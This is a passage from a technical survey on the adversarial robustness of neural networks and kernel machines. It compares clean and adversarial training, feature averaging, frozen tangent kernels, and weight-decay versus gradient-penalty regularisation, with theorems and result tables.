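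Fixed kernels are not always robust. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted kernel ridge regression to the Abalone dataset, a small regression benchmark, and chose the penalty by cross-validation. The $R^2$ fell from 0.57 without an attack to −0.16 under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.1, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 master's thesis that found that Gaussian kernel SVMs were not robust, and attribute their better results to proper tuning.

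### More feature learning, less robustness

Recursive feature machines add feature learning to a kernel. They replace $K(x,z)$ with $K(\sqrt M x,\sqrt M z)$, where the matrix $M$ stretches or shrinks directions in the input. After each fit, the update

$$M\leftarrow\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_x f(x_i)\,\nabla_x f(x_i)^\top$$

stretches the directions in which the predictor changes most. On KMNIST and QMNIST, Yadav and colleagues found ordinary kernel ridge regression clearly more robust than these machines. Robustness also fell with further rounds of feature learning. On FashionMNIST, the two methods were similar.

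The house-number photographs in SVHN illustrate the trade-off. The table compares a Gaussian kernel with the feature machine built on it:

| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Fixed Gaussian kernel | After feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 1/255 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Feature learning raised clean accuracy by 20 percentage points and also raised accuracy at a radius of 2/255, but lowered it at 4/255 and above. At 8/255, the fixed kernel kept 55% of its clean accuracy and the feature machine only 26%. Always predicting "1" would get about 20% on this dataset, so the fixed kernel's score at the largest radius shown is not impressive.

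The update may explain the loss of robustness. Stretching a direction increases the effect of any perturbation along it, and training on clean data does not penalize stretching fragile directions. This fits the feature purification theory, in which clean training learns useful features but contaminates them. However, the matrix $M$ is not a set of hidden neurons, and nobody has checked whether it learns anything like a dense mixture.

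### What remains in conflict

Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the Gaussian and Laplacian kernel machines because they have no random initial function. A lazy network is a kernel machine plus the network's initial output, and that output makes it fragile. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem doesn't cover them either, because it concerns polynomially many random ReLU features on sparse artificial data, and an exact Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features. Clothing and handwritten characters may also be much easier to classify robustly with a fixed measure of similarity.

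Random-feature classifiers are a closer match for a linearised network, since they have finitely many random features. Yadav and colleagues used 10,000 to 60,000 features on the full ten-class tasks. More features made these classifiers more robust, and with enough features, the Gaussian versions were often more robust than clean-trained networks. The features were waves rather than ReLU neurons, so this doesn't refute Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, but it is evidence against extending their conclusion to all random features and all data.

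The effect of width is also unsettled. Li and Telgarsky's bound gets worse as the network gets wider, and they cite a theory by Hassani and Javanmard in which too many random features reduce robustness. Yadav and colleagues observed the opposite and suspect the theory's assumptions about the features are too pessimistic.

One could test the role of the random start directly by adversarially training networks with and without twin neurons on the same images, with the same limit on how far each neuron may move. If only the network with twins became robust, the other network's failure would be due to its random start rather than a lack of learned features.

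## Must the features be learned from attacked data?

Features learned from clean data can be enough for robustness if clean training finds every direction a robust classifier needs, but on some data it provably doesn't. The lower bounds of Wang and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and Li concern the broader claim that robustness requires learned features at all. They do not establish whether those features must come from attacked data.

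### Robust networks that clean training misses

Feature learning alone does not guarantee robustness, even when a robust network exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks and $n$ nearly perpendicular training points of length $\sqrt d$. A robust network for this data is easy to build by giving each training point its own neuron, with a threshold that makes the neuron output zero on all the other points. Changing the network's classification of a training point then takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$, comparable to the length of the input.

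Clean training leads elsewhere. Suppose that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a low enough logistic loss to classify every training point correctly. Earlier theorems then imply that the direction of the weights converges to a point that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

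where $\theta$ contains all the weights and thresholds. Vardi and colleagues prove that every such point is a fragile network. If each class has a constant share of the data, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ along $\sum_i y_ix_i$ flips the answer on every training point, whatever the network's width or starting weights. In a linear classifier, a large margin relative to the weights means a large distance to the decision boundary. In a two-layer network, the two can come apart.

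The theorem covers only small datasets. Even when the inputs are exactly perpendicular and have 3,072 dimensions, it allows at most 1,024 training points. In experiments, however, the same kind of perturbation also flipped almost all labels in much larger datasets.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to large datasets and new inputs by replacing the single points with $k$ clusters. Each cluster has a centre $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$, Gaussian noise around it, and one of two labels $y_j$. A network with one neuron per cluster withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$. Every KKT point classifies new inputs well but fails against a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ along $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training point is more robust than the trained network.

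The conditions are hard to meet when the noise is large. If the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, ten perpendicular clusters meet them only when the data has more than 50 million dimensions. If the clusters instead have a radius of about 1, the theorem allows nine in 3,072 dimensions.

### An example with 100 clusters

Take 10,000 dimensions and 100 perpendicular cluster centres of length 100, half of them positive. The following network averages the centres of each class:

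$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_+,x\rangle)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_-,x\rangle),\qquad w_\pm=\frac1d\sum_{j\in J_\pm}\mu_j .$$

The sets $J_+$ and $J_-$ contain the positive and negative clusters. At a positive centre, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Noise of variance 1 in each coordinate has a length of about 100, but it shifts each neuron's inner product by only about 0.07, so clean accuracy is almost perfect.

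An attacker moves the input a distance $\tau$ against all 50 positive centres and towards all 50 negative ones. The first neuron falls to $1-0.05\,\tau$ and the second rises to $0.05\,\tau$, so the output is

$$f(\mu_j+\delta)=1-\tau\sqrt{k/d}=1-0.1\,\tau .$$

It reaches zero at $\tau=10$, a tenth of the length of the harmless noise.

Suppose each cluster instead has its own neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\langle\mu_j,x\rangle/d-1)$, which outputs 1 at its own centre and 0 at the others. To change the answer, an attacker must turn off the right neuron and turn on a wrong one. The shortest way is to move the input halfway to a centre of the other class, a distance of 71. No classifier could withstand larger perturbations, since inputs from both classes could then reach the same midpoint. Averaging shortens the distance to the decision boundary by a factor of $\sqrt{k/2}\approx7$, because the averaging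 network responds to perturbations along 100 directions when only one matters for a given input.

The minimisation problem suggests why training tends to learn the averages. A neuron with output weight $a$, hidden weights $w$ and bias $b$ adds at least $|a|\sqrt{\|w\|^2+b^2}$ to $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$. The averaging network needs a total of 0.14. A network with one neuron per cluster needs 1 without thresholds and about 100 with the thresholds that make it robust. A KKT point need not be the solution with the smallest norm, so this arithmetic explains the tendency but does not replace the proof.

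### How the averages form during training

Convergence to a KKT point can be extremely slow, with the error shrinking only as $1/\log t$. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore analyze gradient descent over a finite number of steps. They fix the output weights, as Allen-Zhu and Li do, and start from very small random hidden weights.

At the start, the noise makes a positive neuron fire on some examples in every cluster. Each positive example on which it fires adds part of that cluster's centre to its weights. The neuron soon fires on every positive cluster, while the negative examples push it away until it no longer fires on them. If one positive cluster lags behind, its loss gradient is larger, so it catches up. Theorem 4.5 shows that every positive neuron ends up close to

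$$w\approx\lambda\sum_{j\in J_+}\frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2},$$

with the same coefficient $\lambda$ for every positive cluster. The negative neurons average the negative centres in the same way. Clean accuracy is nearly perfect, and robust accuracy is nearly zero at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

These averages make up far more of a neuron than dense mixtures do. In the sparse coding example, a neuron had a cosine of about 0.99 with its main direction. In the cluster example, an averaging neuron has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{50}\approx0.14$ with any one centre, so removing a small contaminant cannot repair it. Much of the difference comes from the thresholds. Allen-Zhu and Li raise them during training so that each neuron becomes selective, whereas in the cluster example the biases stay small and each neuron keeps firing on its whole class.

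The theorem assumes that $d$ is at least of order $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters would mean ten billion dimensions if the constant is 1. In simulations, averaging appeared with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, and raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to 50,000 did not prevent it. But averaging required a small learning rate and small initial weights, so the usual settings for image networks may not produce it in this pure form.

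Li and colleagues also trained on attacked versions of the same artificial data. The neurons partly separated the clusters, and robustness improved greatly. The best $\ell_2$ training radius was 40, almost exactly half the distance between two cluster centres. Adversarial training did more than clean existing features here, because it had to split averages into their parts.

### Finer labels instead of attacks

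A network can also learn robust features from clean data if the labels are more detailed. Theorem 4.7 covers a network trained on the same clean inputs, with each one labelled by its cluster rather than its class. Each group of neurons then learns a single cluster centre, and the network withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ when its cluster predictions are converted back to the two classes. Cluster labels help because the loss then penalises confusion between clusters of the same class, whereas nothing in the two-class loss discourages a neuron from responding to several of them.

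Finer labels alone do not guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues construct a network that classifies every cluster correctly but is as fragile as the averaging network, because each neuron also includes the sum of the cluster centres in its class. Gradient descent from a small initialization does not reach that solution. In the simulations, clean training with cluster labels gave slightly better robustness than adversarial training with two labels.

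To test the idea on images, they trained ResNet18 from random weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10, either with all ten labels or with two merged classes (odd and even digits for MNIST). They scored both networks on the two-class task. Under PGD attacks, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust than those trained with two as the radius grew. But networks given ordinary ten-class training are far from robust, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed. If averaging is part of the problem in photographs, labels such as "dog" are probably too coarse to separate the features that matter.

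### When only the last layer needs attacks

A different data model supports a more general use of clean features. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, consider regression problems in which the target depends on only a few directions of the input:

$$\mathbb E[y\mid x]=g(Ux).$$

The $k$ rows of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $k$ is much smaller than the dimension $d$. This is a multi-index model. The goal is to minimise the expected squared error under the worst $\ell_2$ perturbation of length $\varepsilon$.

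Write $x_\parallel=Ux$ for the relevant part of the input and $x_\perp$ for the rest. The key assumption is that $y$ and $x_\parallel$ are jointly independent of $x_\perp$. Theorem 1 says that, for any predictor $f$, averaging out the irrelevant part gives a predictor that is at least as robust:

$$h(z)=\mathbb E\big[f(z,x_\perp)\big].$$

To see why, consider an attacker who changes only $x_\parallel$ and chooses the perturbation $\delta$ without looking at $x_\perp$. Independence and the squared loss then give

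$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x_\parallel+\delta,x_\perp)-y)^2\mid x_\parallel,y\big]=(h(x_\parallel+\delta)-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{x_\perp}\big[f(x_\parallel+\delta,x_\perp)\big].$$

The variance cannot be negative, so even under this restricted attacker, $f$'s loss is at least as high as $h$'s. An unrestricted attacker cannot raise $h$'s loss any further, because $h$ ignores $x_\perp$. The same directions are therefore optimal with and without attacks. The squared loss allows this exact decomposition, but Jensen's inequality gives the same comparison for any loss convex in the prediction, including the logistic loss.

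The training method follows from the theorem. The algorithm first trains the hidden weights on clean data, and these weights must cover all the relevant directions. It then freezes them, draws random biases, and trains only the output weights on attacked data. The number of examples needed for the second stage doesn't depend on $d$. For Gaussian inputs and polynomial targets, the first stage needs on the order of $d$ examples if there is one relevant direction and $d^2$ if there are several, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired accuracy. The guarantee for several directions also requires the target's average curvature to involve all of them. The analysis assumes that one can solve the second-stage optimisation, which is convex in the output weights but still contains the attacker's hard maximisation.

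In this model, a relevant feature may itself be fragile. The second stage can give such a feature less weight, as in the theory that adversarial training drops non-robust features, but it does so without changing the hidden layer.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues tested the method with one relevant direction among 100, networks of 100 neurons and $\varepsilon=1$. Training the network on clean data first gave considerably lower error under attack than training all layers adversarially from random weights. Each step used fresh examples, so the difference didn't come from repeatedly fitting the same training set. Adversarial training can evidently make the right direction harder to find.

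### Correlated inputs and pixel-wise attacks

Without independence, the best direction for robust prediction can differ from the one that determines the label. Suppose that $y=\langle u,x\rangle$ and that $x$ is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best linear predictor under attack has weights

$$w^*=(\Sigma+cI)^{-1}\Sigma u$$

for some $c>0$ that depends on the attack radius. Take two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and a label equal to the first. Clean training ignores the second input. With $c=0.5$, the robust weights are about 0.53 and 0.25. The second input carries information about the first, so the predictor can spread its weight over both and become harder to attack. A last layer that sees only the clean feature cannot recover this option.

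An $\ell_\infty$ attacker causes a similar problem even when all inputs are independent. For small radii, the best weights are approximately $u-c\,\mathrm{sign}(u)$, where $c$ is a different small constant. For example, subtracting 0.1 from each entry of $(0.8,\,0.6)$ gives $(0.7,\,0.5)$, which points in a different direction. Neither condition of the theorem fits most image experiments well, because pixels in photographs are strongly correlated and the attacks are usually $\ell_\infty$.

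### Kernels taken from trained networks

Experiments on photographs can separate the two stages by freezing a trained network's neural tangent kernel. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, first trained ResNet-18 for $t$ epochs on clean or attacked images. They then discarded its output and trained the linear model

$$f(x)=\langle\theta-\theta_t,\ \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\rangle$$

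for another 100 epochs. This is the same kind of linearised network as in the lazy regime, but expanded around $\theta_t$ instead of the random start. For $t>0$, its fixed features therefore come from a network that has already learned from images.

The results for CIFAR-10, with $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 4/255, are as follows. All the trained kernels come from networks after 100 epochs:

| Source of the kernel | Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
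|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | clean | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Random weights | adversarial | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Clean training | clean | 85.1% | 41.4% |
| Clean training | adversarial | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Adversarial training | clean | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| Adversarial training | adversarial | 81.2% | 57.5% |

Ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.6% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy. A frozen kernel from adversarial training therefore preserved robustness even though the second stage used only clean images. Stopping the first stage after 10 epochs raised robust accuracy to 62.1%.

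The results for the kernel from clean training are more surprising. The clean-trained network had essentially no robust accuracy, yet a new linear model on its final kernel reached 41.4% robust accuracy, with an uncertainty of nearly 10 points. Loo and colleagues suggest that the original network fitted most of the data early in training, when its kernel was still fragile, and that its output retained those early contributions. Adversarial training on the frozen clean kernel then produced the highest robust accuracy in the table. Taken at face value, this is the image counterpart of the multi-index result, since the features came from clean training and only the model on top of them was trained adversarially.

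The 76.2% is uncertain because, as Loo and colleagues acknowledge, PGD is an unproven test for linearised networks. In such a network, the on/off pattern of the ReLUs multiplies the trainable part, so the output can jump when a perturbation switches a neuron. The input gradient does not reflect these jumps, so an attack that follows it could miss them. However, the model on the random kernel has the same kind of jumps, and PGD still reduced its accuracy to zero, so the jumps do not always protect a model. A black-box attack like the one Yadav and colleagues used would help show whether the 76.2% is reliable.

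The main pattern also appeared at a radius of 8/255. A clean second stage on the adversarial kernel reached 49.2% robust accuracy, ordinary adversarial training reached 35.8%, and the clean kernel reached 32.3%.

The clean second stage produced a more robust network when the features were frozen. Loo and colleagues started from the network with 10 epochs of adversarial training and repeated that stage, but allowed the kernel to change. Robust accuracy was about 45%, compared with 62% when the kernel was frozen, even though the kernel changed only slightly. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that clean retraining of the layers above frozen robust ones left no robustness.

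### How the kernel changes under attack

Clean and adversarial training both changed the kernel quickly, and it then nearly stopped changing, usually within the first 30 of 100 epochs. When Loo and colleagues switched from clean to attacked images after 50 epochs, the kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start of training. The clean kernel was evidently closer to the adversarial kernel than to the random initial kernel, as purification would predict, although a kernel distance cannot identify which part of the features changed. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, a 2023 follow-up, reports that the kernel can keep changing later in training and measures it separately on clean and attacked images.

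To see which features gain importance, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split the kernel's prediction into parts. If $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the kernel matrix $K(X,X)$ on the training inputs $X$, and $Y$ contains their labels, the fully trained kernel machine is

$$f(x)=\sum_i \phi_i(x),\qquad \phi_i(x)=\frac{\langle v_i,Y\rangle}{\lambda_i}\,K(x,X)\,v_i .$$

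Each function $\phi_i$ is a feature in a broader sense than a neuron's weight vector. A feature is useful if its sign predicts the label better than guessing, and robust if an attacker cannot reduce its accuracy to zero. Researchers can therefore inspect robust and non-robust features directly instead of building stand-in images for them.

Robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues. During training, the unlearned part of feature $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$, with the learning rate scaling $t$, so a feature with a tenfold larger eigenvalue is learned in a tenth of the time. A network trained on clean data would therefore learn robust features first and fragile ones later. The top features also looked similar across seven kernel architectures on images of cars and planes.

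Tsilivis and Kempe found that keeping only the robust features of a clean model was not enough for robust classification. In practical networks, adversarial training rotated the kernel towards new robust features and greatly increased the weight of robust features relative to fragile ones. It therefore both learned and reweighted features, which goes beyond strict purification.

Their result seems to conflict with the 76.2% that Loo and colleagues obtained from a clean kernel, but the features that proved insufficient came from infinitely wide networks, whose kernels do not change during training. Loo and colleagues used a kernel that had adapted to the images, and they retrained the weights of all its features instead of selecting a robust subset. The two kinds of kernel also have different weaknesses. Attacks computed from the initial kernel fooled wide networks that Tsilivis and Kempe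 trained in the lazy regime, but such attacks did not transfer at all to Loo and colleagues' fully trained ResNets.

### Which data allow clean features?

The cluster results and the multi-index result are compatible, even though the cluster data satisfy the independence assumption exactly. The label depends on the input only through the $k$ directions of the cluster centres, and the noise in all other directions is independent of it. An optimal robust predictor can therefore ignore everything outside those directions. But clean training with two labels retains only two averages of those directions.

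A robust last layer cannot recover information lost in the averages. In the example with 100 clusters, a perturbation of length 10 can move a positive and a negative centre to inputs with identical hidden activations. Any last layer then gives both inputs the same label and misclassifies one of them. To prevent this, the hidden weights have to change, through attacked data, finer labels or another signal that separates the clusters.

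The sparse coding model is a third case. Its label depends on all $d$ directions, so none can be discarded as irrelevant under the multi-index theorem. The dense mixtures lie within these directions, and no theorem here shows whether retraining only the last layer on attacked inputs would remove their effect.

| Data and attack | What clean training finds | Are these features enough? |
|---|---|---|
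| Few relevant directions, independent of the rest, $\ell_2$ attack | All relevant directions, under further conditions | Yes, with a robustly trained last layer |
| Many clusters with two labels, $\ell_2$ attack | One average for each class | No |
| Many clusters with a label each, $\ell_2$ attack | Each centre separately | Yes, without any attacked data |
| Correlated inputs, or an $\ell_\infty$ attack | The direction that determines the label | Not in general |
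| Sparse coding model | The right directions plus dense mixtures | Unproven |

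## What do these theories say norm and gradient penalties cannot do?

Weight decay cannot remove dense mixtures in the sparse coding model. Allen-Zhu and Li prove this, because clean training in their theorem includes weight decay and still produces a network with almost no robust accuracy. None of the theorems discussed so far rules out gradient penalties. Simple calculations suggest that a gradient penalty could purify features in the sparse coding model, but that in the patch model it could suppress a robust feature that adversarial training keeps.

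We call a prediction proved if a theorem states it, implied if it follows from a theorem by a short argument, and suggested if it rests on a simplified calculation.

### Weight decay in the clean-training theorem

For each neuron, Allen-Zhu and Li add this term to the logistic loss:

$$\lambda\Big(\frac{\|w_i\|_2^2}{2}+\frac{\|w_i\|_2^3}{3}\Big).$$

The squared part is ordinary weight decay. The cubic part imitates weight decay in a network with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training. The main text sets $\lambda=(\log\log\log\log d)/d$, and the appendix uses one fewer logarithm. The logarithms only absorb constants, so $\lambda$ is essentially $1/d$, or 0.000001 when $d$ is a million. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the result "trivially extends" to other values.

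The gradient of this penalty is $\lambda(1+\|w_i\|)\,w_i$, which is parallel to the weight vector. Each step therefore shrinks the main component and the mixture by the same percentage and leaves the neuron's direction unchanged. Meanwhile, the loss keeps pushing the weights towards $Mw^*$. The two forces balance when

$$\lambda\,(1+\|w_i\|)\,w_i=\mathbb E\big[\,s(x)\,y\,\mathbf 1[\text{neuron } i \text{ fires}]\,x\,\big].$$

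The earlier gradient calculation showed that the right-hand side is of order $1/d$ along the neuron's own direction and of order $k/d^2$ along every other direction. The ratio of the second to the first is $k/d$ for any $\lambda$. A stronger penalty therefore shrinks the neuron's weights without making it purer, until the weights are too small to pass the threshold and the neuron stops firing.

A pure neuron cannot satisfy this equation, because the left-hand side would have a component along only one direction, while the right-hand side has a component along every direction. Allen-Zhu and Li call a robust network another global minimum of the clean training objective in their setting, but this can be only approximately true when the objective includes weight decay.

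In the example with a million dimensions and 145 active directions, the mixture makes up only about 2% of each neuron's squared length, so the penalty does little to target it. Deleting every mixture would lower the penalty by about 2.5% and the network's output by about 2%. Shrinking all the weights by 1% would lower the penalty by about as much, but the output by only about 1%. Weight decay therefore favours shrinking the weights over removing the mixtures.

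This argument depends on the $\ell_2$ norm. If each dictionary direction is a single input coordinate, the absolute weights in the mixture add up to 145, compared with 1 for the main component, so the mixture makes up 99% of the neuron's $\ell_1$ norm. An $\ell_1$ penalty also pushes all nonzero weights toward zero with equal force, regardless of their size. With all constants set to 1, the loss pushes the main component with a force of $10^{-6}$ and each small component with a force of $1.45\times10^{-10}$. An $\ell_1$ coefficient between those values would hold the mixture at zero while letting the main component grow.

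That result is only suggested, and it requires the dictionary to match the coordinates. A feature spread over many pixels has a large $\ell_1$ norm even when it is pure. This may be one reason an $\ell_1$ penalty on pixel weights did not help Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits.

### When the smallest norm is fragile

On some data, a norm penalty favours the fragile network. Vardi and colleagues prove that, for nearly perpendicular training points, every KKT point of the minimum-norm problem is fragile. This includes the smallest-norm network that classifies each training point with a margin of at least 1. Exactly minimising the training loss plus a very weak $\ell_2$ penalty on all the weights and thresholds leads to such a network, up to scale. The theorem therefore implies that this penalty cannot make the network robust.

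In the earlier example with 100 clusters, the robust network has a larger norm penalty than the fragile network that averages each class, mostly because of its thresholds. Weight decay often leaves thresholds out, but even then the robust network's penalty is about 2, which is 14 times the fragile network's.

The robust network does, however, have the smaller input gradient. At a cluster centre, its gradient has length 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the averaging network. Noise can switch on the averaging network's second neuron, which raises its gradient to 0.1. A gradient penalty therefore favours the robust network on this data, but no theorem shows that gradient descent with this penalty would get all the way from one average per class to one neuron per cluster.

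### A weakness that weight decay does remove

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) describes a kind of fragility that weight decay provably reduces. The paper assumes that all training inputs lie in a linear subspace that leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions unused. Each gradient step on the loss adds multiples of the inputs to the weights, so the weights keep their random initial values along the unused dimensions.

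An attacker can exploit these leftovers. With standard random initialisation, the input gradient along the unused dimensions has length at least $\sqrt{q\ell/2d}$, where $q$ is the share of neurons active at the input. If half the neurons are active and nearly all dimensions are unused, this bound is about 0.5. When there are many more unused dimensions than neurons, one perturbation direction can change the network's answer on any input in the subspace.

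Weight decay shrinks the leftovers at every step, and the loss never restores them. Theorem 6.2 gives the bound

$$\|\text{gradient along the unused dimensions}\|\;\le\;(1-\eta\lambda)^T\sqrt{\frac{2q\ell}{d}}$$

after $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. If $\eta\lambda=0.0001$, the bound falls tenfold in about 23,000 steps.

The sparse coding model differs because every dictionary direction appears in the data, so the loss rebuilds the mixture as fast as weight decay removes it. Starting with smaller weights wouldn't help either, because the mixture forms during training. In the subspace model, smaller initial weights work as well as weight decay. Melamed and colleagues confirmed this on digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights made a three-layer network more robust to attacks along the unused dimensions but had almost no effect on attacks within the 32 dimensions.

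Photographs fall between the two models. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, but the data still vary slightly in the others. Weight decay might remove part of the fragility there, and the loss might maintain the rest.

### Gradient penalties see the mixture

Allen-Zhu and Li do not analyse gradient penalties, but their model is simple enough for a rough calculation. Suppose there is one neuron for each direction, and that neuron $j$ fires exactly when direction $j$ is active, which has probability $p=k/d$. The input gradient is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors. Its average squared length is

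$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_xf(x)\|_2^2=p(1-p)\sum_j\|w_j\|_2^2\;+\;p^2\,\Big\|\sum_jw_j\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is weight decay. The second penalises whatever the neurons have in common, and what they have in common is the mixture. In the numerical example, the parts contribute as follows:

| | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| Main components | 145 | 0.02 |
| Mixtures | 3 | 442 |

A small overlap between the mixtures and the main components adds another 6. The mixtures account for about three quarters of the squared gradient, although they are only 2% of the squared weights. The gradient lengths are about 21 for the mixtures and 12 for the main components, which matches the earlier attack calculation.

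Deleting the mixtures would cut the gradient's total length from about 24 to 12 and reduce the output by about 2%. Shrinking the weights enough to shorten the gradient as much would halve the output. Purification therefore lowers a gradient penalty with much less loss of output.

In this simplified model, the penalty removes the mixtures completely. Suppose the objective is the clean loss plus $\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathbb E\|\nabla_xf\|_2^2$, and every neuron is pure and has length $\alpha$. The loss pushes neuron $j$ along its own direction with a force of about $G/d$, where $G$ is a positive constant that depends on the loss, and the penalty pulls back with a force of $\mu\alpha p$. Along any other direction, both forces are smaller by the same factor $p$, at about $pG/d$ and $\mu\alpha p^2$, so if they balance along the neuron's own direction, they balance along all the others too.

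With the firing pattern fixed, this objective is strictly convex, so the pure network is its only minimum. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a network of pure features withstands perturbations just under $1/\sqrt k$. Together, these results suggest that a gradient penalty could achieve the same robustness as adversarial training in the sparse coding model. A proof would still have to handle input noise and firing patterns that change during training.

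### Small gradients without robustness

A small gradient is not enough for robustness, because shrinking all the weights also makes the gradient small. To first order, the distance to the decision boundary is $|f(x)|/\|\nabla_xf(x)\|_2$. In the example, this is about 0.04 before purification and 0.08 afterwards. Halving all the weights and thresholds instead halves both the output and the gradient, so the distance stays at about 0.04. The clean loss limits this shrinking, because reducing the output on correctly classified inputs raises the loss.

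Penalising the loss gradient instead of the output gradient creates another problem. The loss gradient is $s(x)$ times as long as the output gradient, and $s(x)$ approaches zero as the network becomes more confident. If an input has a margin of 1, multiplying the weights and thresholds by 5 makes its loss gradient about eight times shorter, but an attacker still needs the same perturbation. Determining whether a penalty has purified anything therefore requires comparing the output gradient with the margin.

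### An attack that acts like a penalty

Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem on adversarial training comes close to being a theorem about gradient penalties, because its strongest guarantee is for training with the fast gradient method. For $\ell_2$ attacks of length $\tau$, that method uses the perturbation

$$\delta=-\,\tau\,y\,\frac{\nabla_xf(x)}{\|\nabla_xf(x)\|_2}.$$

If this perturbation does not switch any neuron on or off, the loss on the attacked input is exactly

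$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(-y f(x)+\tau\,\|\nabla_xf(x)\|_2\big)\Big).$$

This is clean training with a gradient penalty inside the logistic loss, and its weight updates also match those from training on the attacked input. With the firing pattern fixed, a gradient step on the formula moves each active neuron along $s\,(yx-\tau\nabla_xf/\|\nabla_xf\|_2)$, with $s$ evaluated at the attacked input. This equals the attacked-input update, $s\,y\,(x+\delta)$.

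The theorem therefore implies that, in the limit of many dimensions, a penalty of this form should purify features almost as well as the attack does. The proof shows that the neurons that do switch have little effect in that limit. One of the proof's error terms is of order $k^{2.5}/d$, which is about 0.25 in the example with all constants set to 1. The output is about 1, so the equivalence is only rough at that size. Also, the usual gradient penalty is added outside the loss, so it may not shrink on inputs that the network classifies with a wide margin.

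Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a related result for the limit of small attacks. They study two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay and an objective they call "loosely equivalent" to adversarial training. This objective is the clean loss plus a term for how far an attacker can push the output towards the wrong label. For the absolute-error loss, it matches adversarial training exactly.

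In their theorem, the amount of data $n$ and the width grow while the attack radius $\varepsilon$ and the weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$ shrink. The best networks then approach a classifier that has the lowest achievable clean loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B},\qquad \alpha=\lim\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the inputs, and the Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any infinitely wide network that represents $f$. In the limit, the attack term becomes a gradient penalty. One permitted choice is $\varepsilon=\lambda=n^{-1/3}$, which gives a radius of 0.01 for a million training examples.

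This is evidence against any general gap between attacks and gradient penalties at small radii. But the theorem concerns networks that minimise the objective almost exactly. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds these networks or which hidden features they use. It also assumes the data have positive density throughout the input region, which isn't true of photographs. At an ordinary radius, the two methods can give different results. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a gradient penalty reached 51.6% robust accuracy and training on three-step PGD attacks reached 56.2%, with similar clean accuracy.

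### When a penalty suppresses a robust feature

The patch model shows how the first-order approximation can fail at a larger radius. Li and Li do not study gradient penalties, but we can put their simulation's numbers into the first-order formula. The robust feature has strength 2 in one patch, the non-robust feature has strength 1 in fifteen patches, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius is 1.2. The activation is $z^3/3$ for $z$ between 0 and 1.

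Consider a neuron for the correct class that has learned only the robust feature, with weight $A$, and leave out noise and all its other weights. Its output on an image is $(2A)^3/3=2.67A^3$, and the $\ell_1$ norm of its input gradient is $A(2A)^2=4A^3$. The first-order estimate of its output under attack is

$$2.67A^3-1.2\times4A^3=-2.13A^3 .$$

The real attack can only reduce the robust feature's strength from 2 to 0.8, which leaves an output of $(0.8A)^3/3=0.17A^3$. For a neuron that has learned only the non-robust feature, with weight $B$, the approximation gives $5B^3-1.2\times15B^3=-13B^3$, while the real attack reduces the output to zero. Using the approximation therefore correctly rules out the non-robust feature but wrongly rules out the robust one too.

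The positive value of 0.17 is not a guarantee of robustness, since an attacker could also raise the output of the wrong class.

Differentiating these expressions shows how each feature grows early in training. A positive number in the table means that the feature grows, and a negative number means that it shrinks:

| Training | Robust feature, growth divided by $A^2$ | Non-robust feature, growth divided by $B^2$ |
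|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 15 |
| Full-strength attack, radius 1.2 | 0.51 | 0 |
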